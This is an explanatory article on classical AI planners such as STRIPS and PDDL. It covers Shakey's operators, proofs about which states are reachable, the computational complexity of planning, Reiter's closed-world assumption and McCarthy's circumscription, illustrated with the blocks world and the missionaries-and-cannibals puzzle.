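# Classical AI planners, the frame problem and the limits of a written list of actions

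## What is a classical planner, and what is it given before it starts?

A classical planner is a computer program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. It works entirely from a description that a person writes before the program runs, which lists the things that exist, the facts that can be true of them, and the actions that can change those facts. The best-known early example is STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), which Fikes and Nilsson introduced in *STRIPS* (1971) as the planning program for a mobile robot.

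The word "classical" refers to a set of simplifying assumptions. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) defines the classical planning problem as one in which the world stays in one state until a single agent changes it by taking an action from a given set. TU Wien's lecture slides *Einführung in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) list the usual assumptions. The world is fully observable, so no relevant fact is hidden from the planner, and deterministic, so an action has only one possible outcome in a given state. It is also finite, static (nothing changes unless the agent acts) and discrete, which means among other things that no action is half done. Hardly any real situation meets all of these conditions, but many come close enough for the method to be useful.

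### Fetching a book

Suppose Ann wants a book from another room in her house. A description for a planner might start with four facts: Ann is in the hall, the book is in the study, Ann's hands are empty, and the hall and the study adjoin. Together these facts make up a *state*, a description of the world at one moment. The fourth fact stays the same, but the first three can change as Ann moves about. Planning researchers call facts that can change *fluents*.

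The description also needs *operators*, and two are enough here. An operator, or action schema, is a written description of a type of action, listing its preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false.

| Operator | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk(x, y) | Ann is in x; x and y adjoin | Ann is in y | Ann is in x |
| take(b, x) | Ann is in x; b is in x; Ann's hands are empty | Ann holds b | b is in x; Ann's hands are empty |

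The letters are blanks, and filling them with particular objects gives a *ground action*, such as walk(hall, study) or take(book, study). The *goal* is a condition that the final state must meet, here that Ann is in the hall and holds the book. A *plan* is a sequence of ground actions that leads from the starting state to one that meets the goal. One plan here is walk(hall, study), take(book, study), walk(study, hall).

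To find the plan, the program has to *search*. In the starting state, the only ground action whose preconditions are met is walking to the study. Once there, Ann can take the book or walk back to where she started. Taking the book allows a third step that achieves the goal. With two rooms and one book, anyone can work this out by eye. But there are 20<sup>10</sup> ways, about ten trillion, to spread ten books over twenty rooms, and a program that tried everything in turn would take far too long. Much of the research on planning has therefore looked for ways to avoid trying everything.

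### From the General Problem Solver to PDDL

*Readings in Planning* (Allen, Hendler and Tate, 1990), an anthology of the field's main papers, opens its chapter on "Beginnings" with three programs. The first is the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell and Simon (1958) described in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. GPS's lasting contribution was a search strategy called means-ends analysis. The program compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks for an operator that would reduce it. If that operator's preconditions do not yet hold, the program makes them a new goal and works on them in the same way.

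In Ann's case, one difference is that she does not hold the book. The take operator removes this difference, but it requires her to be in the study. Being in the study therefore becomes a goal, although nobody asked for it. This is an *instrumental subgoal*, a condition worth reaching only because it helps to reach a further goal. Planners produced such subgoals from the beginning, simply by reading preconditions off a list.

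The second program, QA3, came out of mathematical logic. *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) describes how QA3 planned by proving theorems. The program took the operators as axioms and tried to prove that a state with the desired properties exists. If the proof is constructive, it shows which operators lead from the starting state to such a state, and that sequence of operators is the plan. QA3 solved the Tower of Hanoi, some problems for a simple robot, and a puzzle about a monkey that must move a box under some bananas and climb up to reach them.

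Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, an early technical note on their own program, found two faults in Green's elegant method. His prover mixed the search for a good sequence of actions with the search for what follows logically within a single state, which made it grossly inefficient. The fault they thought more serious was the frame problem in its original, logical form. The axioms had to state everything that each action leaves unchanged, for example that a box stays where it is when the robot moves. Raphael (1970), in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, also complained that after every step the prover had to establish again each property that had not changed.

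STRIPS, the third program, separated the two searches. It used a theorem prover only within a single state, to check whether an operator's preconditions or the goal held, and used means-ends analysis to move from state to state. When the prover could not derive the goal from the current state, STRIPS kept the unfinished proof and treated it as the difference to be reduced. It then looked for operators whose effects would let the proof continue. Each operator had a precondition, an "add list" of facts it made true and a "delete list" of facts it made false. Any fact on neither list carried over unchanged. On one test, gathering three boxes in one place, STRIPS easily produced a four-step plan. Fikes and Nilsson report that Green's program had solved only a simpler version that needed two steps.

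The robot was Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California developed between 1966 and 1972. In their retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson describe a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, a range-finder and touch-sensitive feelers. They say it was called Shakey because the camera shook badly whenever the cart moved. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's technical reports, describes the software in five levels. The first level was the vehicle and its radio links. The second consisted of elementary commands such as ROLL and TILT, and the third was a library of ready-made routines for tasks such as pushing an object or going somewhere. STRIPS was the fourth level and arranged the routines into plans. The fifth, a program called PLANEX, carried out the plans and checked for failures.

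The SRI group prepared Shakey's surroundings as carefully as its software. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a critic of this style of work, points out that the rooms were bare apart from large painted blocks and wedges, with evenly coloured walls and dark baseboards that gave the camera clean edges to find. He argues in *New Approaches to Robotics* that Shakey worked only because of this engineering. This weakens Shakey as evidence that a short written description can be adequate to a real place, because the group had largely built a place that such a description would fit.

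People kept writing operators the STRIPS way after the robot was no longer in use. As the field grew, each group had its own planning language, which made programs hard to compare. In 1998 Drew McDermott and others drew up a common one, the Planning Domain Definition Language or PDDL, for the first international planning competition. According to TU Wien's slides, most of the languages that PDDL brings together are based on STRIPS. A PDDL task has one part for the predicates and operators of a whole domain, such as parcel delivery, and another for the objects, starting state and goal of a single problem. In the competitions, which have continued since, the organisers supply both parts and the entrants supply only the planner.

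### What the person writes and what the program does

The work was divided the same way in STRIPS. A person must supply five things, all of which appear in the problem Fikes and Nilsson used to demonstrate their program in 1971.

| What a person supplies | In the 1971 problem |
|---|---|
| Objects | The robot, three boxes, four doors, a light switch, four rooms and a corridor |
| Predicates (the kinds of fact that can hold) | Being in a room, being next to something, being pushable, being on or off, and so on |
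| Operators | Seven: go to a location, go next to an item, push one item next to another, go through a door, climb on a box, climb off a box, turn on a light |
| Starting state | The robot and the boxes are in room 1, the boxes are pushable, the light is off |
| Goal | The light is on |

The search is left to the program: which operators to use, with which objects in the blanks, and in what order.

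The real robot, Shakey, also got some facts from its camera while it worked. In *Research and Applications*, SRI's final report for the year to October 1971, Raphael, Duda and colleagues describe an experiment in which Shakey was to meet a box missing from its starting description of 170 formulas. A vision routine would measure the box, name it BOX3, add it to the description and assume, "perhaps optimistically", that the robot could push it. The list of objects could therefore grow during the robot's work, but a programmer had already fixed the predicates and operators.

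In 1971, Fikes and Nilsson called these descriptions "world models" and described STRIPS as searching a space of world models for one in which the goal holds. Each of their world models was a state, a set of logical formulas describing a single moment. The term has since become fashionable again with a broader meaning, and a *world model* is now whatever a system uses to predict what follows from an action. By that standard, the world model in STRIPS also includes the operators, because their add and delete lists are used to predict each action's effects. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson came close to the modern usage in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972), where they wrote that STRIPS needs a model of each action as well as of the world.

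### The light switch

The 1971 problem is a robot version of the monkey and the bananas. The light switch is high on the wall, out of the robot's normal reach. The operator for turning on a light therefore has as its precondition that the robot is standing on a box and that the box is next to the switch. STRIPS found this plan:

1. Go to box 1.
2. Climb on box 1.
3. Climb off box 1.
4. Push box 1 to the light switch.
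5. Climb on box 1.
6. Turn on the light.

Steps two and three achieve nothing. Fikes and Nilsson call the solution "interesting but non-optimal" and attribute the two steps to a search that tended to finish one line of subgoals before trying another. The search was otherwise well directed, since every operator the program tried ended up in the plan. It took 113 seconds, 83 of them spent on theorem proving.

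Shakey could not have carried out this plan because, according to a footnote, it could not climb boxes or turn on light switches. Nothing in the planner's description marked those operators as fictional, and the search treated "climb on box 1" the same way as "go to box 1", which the robot could do. A year later, the same group opened their next paper with a story in which the robot closes a window and turns off a light, though according to a footnote it could do neither.

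A *represented option* is a course of action that the system's world model can describe. An *available option* is one that the system could physically carry out, whether or not its model describes it. For Shakey, turning on the light from the top of a box was a represented option but not an available one.

The robot could also push a box from one room to another, but the 1971 list had no operator for this. Of its seven operators, only "go through a door" changes which room anything is in, and it moves only the robot. "Push" moves a box next to something else in the same room, or up to one of that room's doors. No plan built from that list could move a box to another room. In 1972, Fikes and colleagues gave pushing boxes between rooms as their example of what the robot does in its real surroundings, and by then the planner's list included an operator for it, PUSHTHRU. The robot had already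 been able to roll, push and pass through doorways, but no operator in the earlier list combined these actions.

Raphael and colleagues list ten elementary activities that Shakey could perform, including panning and tilting its head, focusing and taking a picture. They also list the eight operators that STRIPS had at that stage, none of which was for looking at anything. Shakey did look around, because programmers had built picture-taking into the routines for moving and pushing, but the planner could never choose looking as a means to something else.

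A plan can also go wrong when every step in it is represented and available, if the description of the steps' effects is wrong. Fikes and Nilsson recall that when Shakey carried out a plan, the resulting state often differed from the expected one, which is why the system needed PLANEX. Better measurement of the effects of pushing could have made the existing entries on the list more accurate, but it would not have added a missing action such as PUSHTHRU.

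Some researchers at the time saw little point in the search because a robot could be given every procedure it would need in advance. Fikes and Nilsson replied that any such repertoire is finite, and that tasks just outside it call for chaining existing operators into longer ones. They had a good case, since nobody had written down the six steps to the light switch as a procedure, but each step was an instance of an operator that somebody had written. Ann could get her book by calling to her brother in the study and asking him to throw it to her, but a planner whose written list of actions contains only walk and take will never find that plan, however long it searches.

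## Which states can a STRIPS planner reach?

If Ann's brother had thrown her the book, she would have ended up in the hall holding it, just as she does after walking to the study and back. Without that action, the planner has one fewer route to that state but can still reach it. A written list can also make some states unreachable, and a more exact description of what an action does lets us prove which ones.

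### The transition rule

Let P be the set of all *ground facts*, which are the facts that the description can express once particular objects fill the blanks. A state s is then a subset of P, and any fact missing from s counts as false (the closed-world assumption). For a ground action a, write pre(a) for its preconditions, add(a) for its add list and del(a) for its delete list. The action applies in s if s contains every fact in pre(a), and it then produces the state

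s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

To apply an action, the planner crosses out the facts on the action's delete list, then writes in the facts on its add list. When Ann walks from the hall to the study, the planner crosses out "Ann is in the hall", writes in "Ann is in the study" and leaves the book's location unchanged.

Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, state the rule in this form and explain why it is simpler than the original. In 1971 the lists could contain arbitrary formulas of first-order logic, which made it difficult to say exactly what an operator meant, so later researchers usually allowed only simple facts. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, adds first and deletes second, but the result is the same because he does not let a fact appear on both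 lists of one action. The order matters when a fact can be on both. For example, the 1972 operator for going to a box deletes every record of what the robot is next to, then adds a record that it is next to the new box. In the reverse order, the deletion would remove the new record too.

### Why no search can leave the reachable set

The *reachable set* R contains every state that some sequence of the written actions can produce from the starting state. One can build it by beginning with the starting state, applying every action that applies, adding the resulting states, and repeating until no new states appear. With n facts in P there are at most 2<sup>n</sup> states, so the process must stop. R is then closed, meaning that any listed action applied in a state of R gives a state in R.

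Every plan stays inside R, by induction on the number of steps. After zero steps the plan is in the starting state, which belongs to R. If the plan is still in R after k steps, the next step applies a listed action to a state in R, and the result is also in R because R is closed.

This argument holds however the program finds its plan. Means-ends analysis, theorem proving, blind trial and lucky guessing must all produce a sequence of listed actions, and every such sequence ends in R. A faster computer can try more sequences in an hour, but it cannot reach a state outside R.

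A similar induction can show, without building R, that a particular state is unreachable. If a property holds at the start and every action preserves it, no state that lacks the property can be reached. In the 1971 light-switch problem, "every box is in room 1" is such a property.

### Three blocks on a table

The standard small example has three blocks, A, B and C, on a table, and a robot hand that can hold one block at a time. The description needs 16 ground facts: six of the form on(x, y), three each of ontable(x), clear(x) and holding(x), and one handempty. A block is clear if it has nothing on top of it and is not in the hand. Each fact can be true or false, so there are 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, combinations, and four operators change which facts are true.

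| Operator | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty | holding(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty |
| put-down(x) | holding(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty | holding(x) |
| stack(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) |
| unstack(x, y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty |

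Filling the blanks with different blocks gives 3 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 18 ground actions. If all three blocks start on the table, R is small enough to build by hand.

| Fewest steps from the start | What the states look like | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All three blocks on the table | 1 |
| 1 | One block in the hand, two on the table | 3 |
| 2 | One block on another, the third on the table | 6 |
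| 3 | One block on another, the third in the hand | 6 |
| 4 | A tower of three | 6 |

The only action possible with a tower of three is to unstack its top block, which leads back to the row above, so the table is complete. There are 22 reachable states, 13 with the hand empty and 9 with it holding a block, or about one in 3,000 of the possible combinations. Most of the rest are nonsense, such as A being on B while B is on A.

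Every action here can be reversed, so a planner that starts in any of the 22 states can reach the other 21. Only one route connects any two states without repeating a state. The longest such routes have eight steps, four to take one tower apart and four to build another.

Bylander's example is a puzzle known as the Sussman anomaly. C is on A, B is on the table next to them, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The four operators solve it in six steps:

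1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

Adding an operator topple(x, y), which knocks block x off block y, shortens some plans but leaves the number of reachable states at 22. The operator requires that x is on y, x is clear and the hand is empty. It makes ontable(x) and clear(y) true and on(x, y) false. The puzzle now takes five steps, because toppling C replaces the first two, and taking apart a tower of three takes two steps instead of four. Toppling has the same effect on the description as unstacking a block and putting it down, since none of the 16 facts distinguishes a block that the hand set down from one that fell.

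Suppose toppling a block x also makes a new fact, cracked(x), true. There are now 19 facts. The planner can crack any block by stacking it on another and knocking it off, then use the hand to arrange the blocks in any of the 22 ways. Each of the three blocks can be cracked or whole, which gives eight combinations, so 8 × 22 = 176 states are reachable. Some moves are now irreversible because no operator mends a cracked block.

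In this example, the new action added routes and the new predicate added states. The predicate added states only because an operator could make cracked(x) true. Without such an operator, there would be 19 facts but still only 22 reachable states. A new action can also add states without a new predicate if the existing vocabulary can describe states that the old actions never produce. For instance, the 16 original facts can describe a hand holding B with A still on top of it. None of the four operators leads to that state, but an operator for lifting a whole stack would. PUSHTHRU was an addition of this kind, because the 1971 vocabulary could already describe a box in another room. Without new facts, new actions cannot raise the number of reachable states above 2<sup>n</sup>, the number of combinations of the n existing facts.

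Whoever describes a world for a planner chooses the vocabulary, even when the world is this simple. Bylander describes the same three blocks without a hand, using 12 facts and 18 operators that each move a block directly from one place to another. In this version the puzzle takes three steps, and the nine states with a block in the hand no longer exist.

### Stored chains of actions

A planner can also extend its own list by storing sequences of actions that have worked before. Fikes and colleagues gave STRIPS this ability in 1972. After solving a problem, the program replaced the specific boxes, doors and rooms in its plan with variables and stored the result as a *macro-operator*, a chain of actions that it could later use as one step. It could also leave out any actions in the chain that a new problem did not need.

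Fikes and colleagues tested macro-operators on a series of five problems in which the robot moved between rooms and pushed boxes together. Macro-operators cut the time for the second problem from 9 minutes 42 seconds to 3 minutes 54 seconds, and for the fourth from 14 minutes 9 seconds to 4 minutes 37 seconds. On the third they saved only about half a minute. The fifth problem needed an eleven-step plan, which STRIPS could not find without macro-operators.

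Even so, macro-operators add nothing to the reachable set. When STRIPS used one, it applied the component actions in order, each with its own add and delete lists. Replacing the macro-operator with its components gives an ordinary plan that ends in the same state. The goal of the fifth problem had therefore been reachable, although the plain search had failed to reach it. The earlier version of toppling a block, in which nothing cracked, was in effect also a macro-operator, made of unstack and put-down.

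Macro-operators let the program add procedures to the finite repertoire that Fikes and Nilsson had in mind in 1971, but only procedures made from operators that a person supplied.

### How hard is it to find a plan?

The failure on the fifth problem shows a second limit, the difficulty of finding a plan that exists. Bylander studied how hard it is, in the worst case, to decide whether a planning problem has a solution, and proved that this question is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class. Computer scientists generally assume that no fast method solves them all, though nobody had proved it when Bylander wrote.

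The first half of the proof shows that a modest amount of memory is enough to tell whether a plan exists. With n facts, the shortest plan has fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> steps, because a longer one would pass through some state twice, and cutting out the loop would shorten it. Such a plan could be far too long to store, but a program can check that it exists without storing it. To find out whether a route of at most N steps connects two states, the program tries every state as a possible halfway point and checks each half the same way. About n rounds of halving reduce 2<sup>n</sup> steps to one, and the program stores only a few states per round.

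The second half shows that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Bylander translated a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a planning problem. Its facts record the symbol in each cell of the machine's memory tape, along with the machine's position and internal state. Three operators carry out each step. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input, so a program that could quickly solve every planning problem could also quickly solve every problem in PSPACE.

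Each operator in this translation has at most two preconditions and two effects, so keeping individual actions simple does not make planning easy. Later work showed that planning is just as hard with two preconditions and one effect. With one precondition and one effect, the exact difficulty was still unknown in February 2026, according to Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*. They looked for sets of such actions that make the shortest plan as long as possible. For six facts the maximum was 39 steps, and confirming that no set requires a longer plan took about two weeks on one processor core.

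Bylander notes that his results hold for every kind of planner, as the reachability proof does. More computing power eases Bylander's limit, because the planner can find plans it would otherwise have missed, but it doesn't change which states are reachable. Worst-case results are also a poor guide to any one domain. Bylander points out that a slightly modified blocks world is easy however many blocks there are. A program can always put everything on the table and then build the towers it wants, although finding the shortest plan is much harder.

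### What richer languages change

A plain STRIPS operator always has the same effects, so an author who wants toppling to crack only glass blocks has to write two toppling operators. ADL (Action Description Language), which Pednault introduced in the late 1980s and PDDL largely absorbed, allows *conditional effects*, so a single operator for toppling x can make cracked(x) true only when x is glass. ADL also allows preconditions that use "or", "not" and "for all".

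Nebel (2000), in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms*, compared a family of languages ranging from basic STRIPS to something close to ADL. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in all of them, but they differ in how concisely they can express a domain and its plans. Replacing conditional effects with a separate plain operator for every combination of conditions makes the number of operators grow exponentially. Nebel proved that a compact translation exists if plans may become polynomially longer, but not if they may grow only in proportion to their original length. ADL makes the blocks world much shorter to write down, but "glass" and "cracked" still have to be in the vocabulary.

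Numbers make a bigger difference, because they can make the set of reachable states infinite. The version of PDDL used in the 2002 planning competition, described in *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003), lets an author attach numbers to objects, such as the amount of water in a jug. *Novelty Heuristics, Multi-Queue Search, and Portfolios for Numeric Planning* (2024) defines a numeric planning problem as having finitely many variables but possibly infinitely many states. If every fall adds one to a number dents(x), for example, the reachable set of the three-block world becomes infinite. Its states still differ only in how the blocks are arranged and in the values of three numbers, so none of them adds a new kind of fact, as the first crack did.

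Fox and Long deliberately kept the list of actions finite. An action in their language cannot take an arbitrary number as an argument, which rules out "fly at altitude h" unless h has a finite set of possible values. Their practical reason was that many planners fill in every action's arguments before they start to search. Their philosophical reason was that "there are only a finite number of objects in the world" and that numbers exist only as values of those objects' attributes.

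Function symbols remove that restriction. A function symbol builds new names out of old ones, so if A is a block, copy(A) can name another, copy(copy(A)) a third, and so on without end. Erol and colleagues proved that the question of whether a plan exists is then *semidecidable*. A program that tries all plans in order of length will eventually find one if there is one, but no program can recognise every case in which there is none. This holds even if operators delete nothing and have at most one precondition each. Without function symbols, and with finitely many objects, the question is always decidable. Conditional effects do not affect decidability, although some researchers had taken an earlier undecidability theorem to be about them.

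If a complete search of a finite classical problem finds no plan, the goal is unreachable. With function symbols, a search may never finish, and the person running it cannot always tell whether it will eventually find a plan. It is still decidable, however, whether a plan exists with at most a given number of steps. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for systems that mix continuous and discrete change, where a planner's failure to find a plan does not show that the problem has no solution.

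*Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) reports that Corrêa and colleagues extended PDDL in 2024 to let actions create and remove objects during a plan. The domain's author no longer has to list every possible object in advance, and Corrêa and colleagues showed that planning again becomes semidecidable. The induction still holds, because it needs only a set of states that the listed actions cannot leave, and that set can be infinite. In the blocks world, such an action might saw a piece off one of three blocks to make a fourth. Four blocks give 25 facts and 125 reachable states, all arrangements of blocks on a table or in a hand. Sawing more blocks adds more arrangements, but no state can include a cracked block unless the author has put "cracked" into the vocabulary.

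## What does the closed-world assumption rule out?

When three blocks stand separately on a table, the starting state lists seven of the 16 ground facts: each block is on the table, each is clear, and the hand is empty. It leaves out the other nine, such as block A being on block B. Taken literally, this description fits 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, combinations of facts. A classical planner considers only the combination in which all nine missing facts are false.

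### Reiter's rule

Reiter named the closed-world assumption in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), a study of programs that answer questions from a database. Under the *open-world assumption*, such a program accepts only what it can prove and treats anything it can neither prove nor disprove as unknown. Under the *closed-world assumption*, it takes a positive ground fact to be false whenever it finds no proof of it.

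One of Reiter's examples has four teachers and three students:

| Teacher | Students on record |
|---|---|
| a | A, B |
| b | B |
| c | C |
| d | None |

Under the closed-world assumption, the query "Who does not teach B?" returns c and d. An open-world program cannot name anyone, because a missing record does not prove that c doesn't teach B. To give the same answer, it would need eight negative facts stored alongside the four positive ones. The imbalance is usually worse in larger databases. For example, ten books in twenty rooms have ten true locations and 190 false ones.

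The convention is safe only if the records are complete, because it "presumes total knowledge about the domain", as Reiter put it. If nobody knows whether a teaches C, leaving that pair out of the table amounts to recording that a does not teach C. Reiter thought most applications met the condition. An airline, for example, lists all its flights, so someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse can conclude that the flight does not connect them.

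### The trouble with "or"

Suppose the program's only record of Ann's book is that it is in the study or the bedroom. The program cannot prove that the book is in the study, so it assumes that it isn't. It cannot prove that the book is in the bedroom, so it assumes that it isn't there either. Together, these assumptions contradict the record.

Reiter proved that databases in a large class, called *Horn databases*, stay consistent under the closed-world assumption if they are consistent to begin with. Any statement in his databases can be written as a list of alternatives, and in a Horn database each list has at most one positive alternative. Plain facts qualify, and so do rules with a single conclusion, because "if p and q, then r" means the same as "not p, or not q, or r". "The book is in the study or in the bedroom" does not qualify because it has two positive alternatives.

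The reason is that every rule holds when the facts the program can prove count as true and all other facts count as false. If the program can prove a rule's conditions, it can also prove the conclusion. Purely negative statements, such as "the book is not in both rooms", also hold unless the program could already prove that the book is in both. In that case, the database was inconsistent from the start.

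In the simplified form of STRIPS that researchers now use, a state is a list of positive facts, so it is a Horn database and can't produce this contradiction. It also can't express that the book is in the study or the bedroom. Whoever writes the state has to pick a room, and if they leave both out, the planner treats the book as being in neither.

*Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Relational Database Theory* (Reiter, 1984) later stated the original assumption together with two companions. *Domain closure* means that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. *Unique names* means that individuals with different names are different individuals. In the table of teachers, we can conclude that every student has a teacher only if we assume there is no fourth student. We can conclude that at least two people do not teach B only if we assume that c and d are not the same person.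 The count of 16 facts in the blocks world relied on both assumptions, since it assumed that there are exactly three blocks and that A is not another name for B.

### Facts, not actions

Researchers often use "closed-world" more loosely, for any planner whose knowledge a programmer fixed in advance. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, contrast such planners with their household robot, which they describe as having incomplete knowledge of objects and actions. Their formal definition is narrower, because the robot's model may lack objects, predicates and effects found in the real environment but shares its set of actions. The system adds only actions for checking its guesses. Similarly, *Language-Augmented Symbolic Planner for Open-World Task Planning* (2024) allows for missing objects, properties and preconditions,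 but not missing actions.

Reiter's rule determines whether a fact is treated as true, and a database of teachers or flights contains no actions. PDDL treats facts and actions separately. According to its original manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), any fact not declared true at the start counts as false unless the domain includes the ":open-world" flag. The flag changes how a planner treats missing facts but does not change the list of actions. Few planners support it, according to the reference site planning.wiki.

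In its strict sense, the closed-world assumption rules out fewer ways of reaching a goal than its name suggests. Suppose Ann's house also has a kitchen, with a door to the study that nobody recorded. A closed-world planner treats the two rooms as not adjoining, so Ann cannot walk from one to the other. Under an open-world assumption, it is unknown whether they adjoin, so the planner still cannot prove the precondition of walk(kitchen, study). In both cases, the planner cannot find a plan through that door that is certain to work.

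When a description is made of plain facts, the closed-world assumption never removes a plan that is certain to work, because such a plan succeeds in every state that fits the description, including the closed-world state. The assumption can add plans, for instance when an action requires that nothing is in the way. It excludes only plans in which Ann gambles that the door exists or goes to look for it. A planner that can sense missing facts has a reason to look only if it treats the door's existence as possible.

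### Five things a classical planner closes

Most of the ways to reach a goal that a classical planner misses are missing for reasons other than the closed-world assumption. Its description also treats four things besides facts as complete, and each can exclude something that Ann could actually do.

| What the description closes | The rule | A means it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | A fact that nobody recorded is false | Walking from the kitchen to the study through the unrecorded door |
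| Objects | A thing that nobody named does not exist | Taking a second copy of the book, which is lying in the hall |
| Vocabulary | A property without a predicate cannot figure in any state or goal | Lighting the study by walking into it, which triggers a motion sensor |
| Actions | Nobody can do what no operator describes | Asking her brother to throw the book |
| Change | Nothing changes except through the listed effects of the planner's own actions | Waiting until her brother brings the book down to dinner |

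Gaps in facts and objects are the easiest to fill. Once someone names the second copy and records where it is, the existing take operator applies to it, because its blanks accept any book. Shakey's vision routine was meant to fill such a gap when it added BOX3. If a plan needs objects that do not exist at the start, the author still has to foresee how many. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) makes this point about classical planning and gives a banking example in which a letter and an account come into existence during the plan.

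In the motion-sensor example, walking is on the list and the study has a name, but the description has no predicate for a room being lit. Nobody can give the planner that goal, and the planner cannot work out that walking would achieve it. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports how Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, performed when a goal and a description used different words. On 134 simulated household tasks, it solved all 59 whose goal predicates appeared in its action model and none of the other 75, which involved heating, cleaning or cooling something. It also failed on every blocks-world problem in which the researchers had renamed the terms in the action model but left the goal in plain words. This result is more telling, because the necessary actions were on the list under other names. When the vocabularies matched and the planner had the full starting state, it solved every task.

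Under the rule about change, a fact stays the same unless an action's listed effects change it, and nothing happens between actions. Logicians found the first part surprisingly hard to write down. Nau's lecture slides for a planning textbook, *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (2025), list events that can upset a robot's plan to fetch an object. In one, somebody else puts the object on the robot, which makes the robot's own next step unnecessary. A robot that monitors its plan can take advantage of this when it happens, but a classical planner cannot plan for it, because the model contains one actor and no outside events.

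Authors leave things out on purpose. Nau says the list of objects need only include those that "matter at the current level of abstraction". This is sensible, since no one could list everything in a harbour or a house. But to judge which objects matter, an author needs some idea of how the robot might reach the goal. An author who pictures Ann walking to the study will list rooms and doors, but probably not her brother.

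### The missionaries, the cannibals and the bridge

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, used an old puzzle to show how much an author decides before any search begins. Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river and find a rowboat that holds two. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals will eat the missionaries. The task is to get all six across.

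McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) starts from Saul Amarel's compact representation of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, which describes each state by the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. One solution takes 11 crossings.

| Crossing | Who is in the boat | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A missionary and a cannibal go over | 220 |
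| 2 | The missionary comes back | 321 |
| 3 | Two cannibals go over | 300 |
| 4 | A cannibal comes back | 311 |
| 5 | Two missionaries go over | 110 |
| 6 | A missionary and a cannibal come back | 221 |
| 7 | Two missionaries go over | 020 |
| 8 | A cannibal comes back | 031 |
| 9 | Two cannibals go over | 010 |
| 10 | A cannibal comes back | 021 |
| 11 | Two cannibals go over | 000 |

Amarel's representation has only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states. Twelve of them break the safety rule, and safe boat crossings can reach 16 of the other 20, so a program needs very little search.

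McCarthy then imagines giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the solver, whom McCarthy calls "an inventive dunce", replies, "Well, they don't say there isn't a bridge." When the questioner rules out bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse, then having the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two people row. When shown the official solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swim up the river and swallow it.

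The solver's suggestions break nearly every rule in the table of five. The bridge is an unnamed object, hanging on to the boat is an unlisted action, a leak is an unlisted property, and the sea monster is a change that nobody on the bank causes. Amarel's three numbers cannot record any of them. McCarthy (1972), in *Representation of the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem*, had already said that from the point of view of knowledge, this elegant formulation "is not the problem but the solution". A person did the difficult part, which was to work out the 32 states from a wish to cross the river and some general knowledge of rivers and boats.

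A missing bridge can also make a goal unreachable. *Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 2003) goes through about 20 variants of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. With four missionaries, four cannibals and a boat for two, the puzzle has no solution. Adding a bridge that two people can cross at once lets any number get across, for example in pairs of one missionary and one cannibal. Amarel's version of the puzzle has a fixed set of states, so it has to be redesigned to include the bridge. McCarthy notes that adding a few sentences is enough in a logical notation that leaves the set of situations open.

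### Circumscription

We could rule out the inventive solver's answers by adding to the puzzle that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat. McCarthy thought this would be cheating, because people solve the puzzle without any such statement. He wanted a general form of reasoning that would lead from the ordinary wording to Amarel's 32 states, and proposed *circumscription*. Roughly, a program gathers the relevant facts and conjectures that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it, given those facts.

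Circumscription takes the facts that A, B and C are blocks and yields the conclusion that they are the only blocks. If someone adds that D is a block, the conclusion no longer follows. Logicians call this kind of reasoning *non-monotonic* because a new premise can cancel an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

Circumscription also handles statements containing "or". If we know only that A is a block or B is a block, Reiter's rule implies that neither is, which contradicts what we know. Circumscription instead considers only the smallest sets of blocks that fit the facts. There are two, one containing only A and the other only B, so either A is the only block or B is. Reiter was persuaded, and wrote in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (1981) that circumscription seemed to capture the closed-world assumption correctly.

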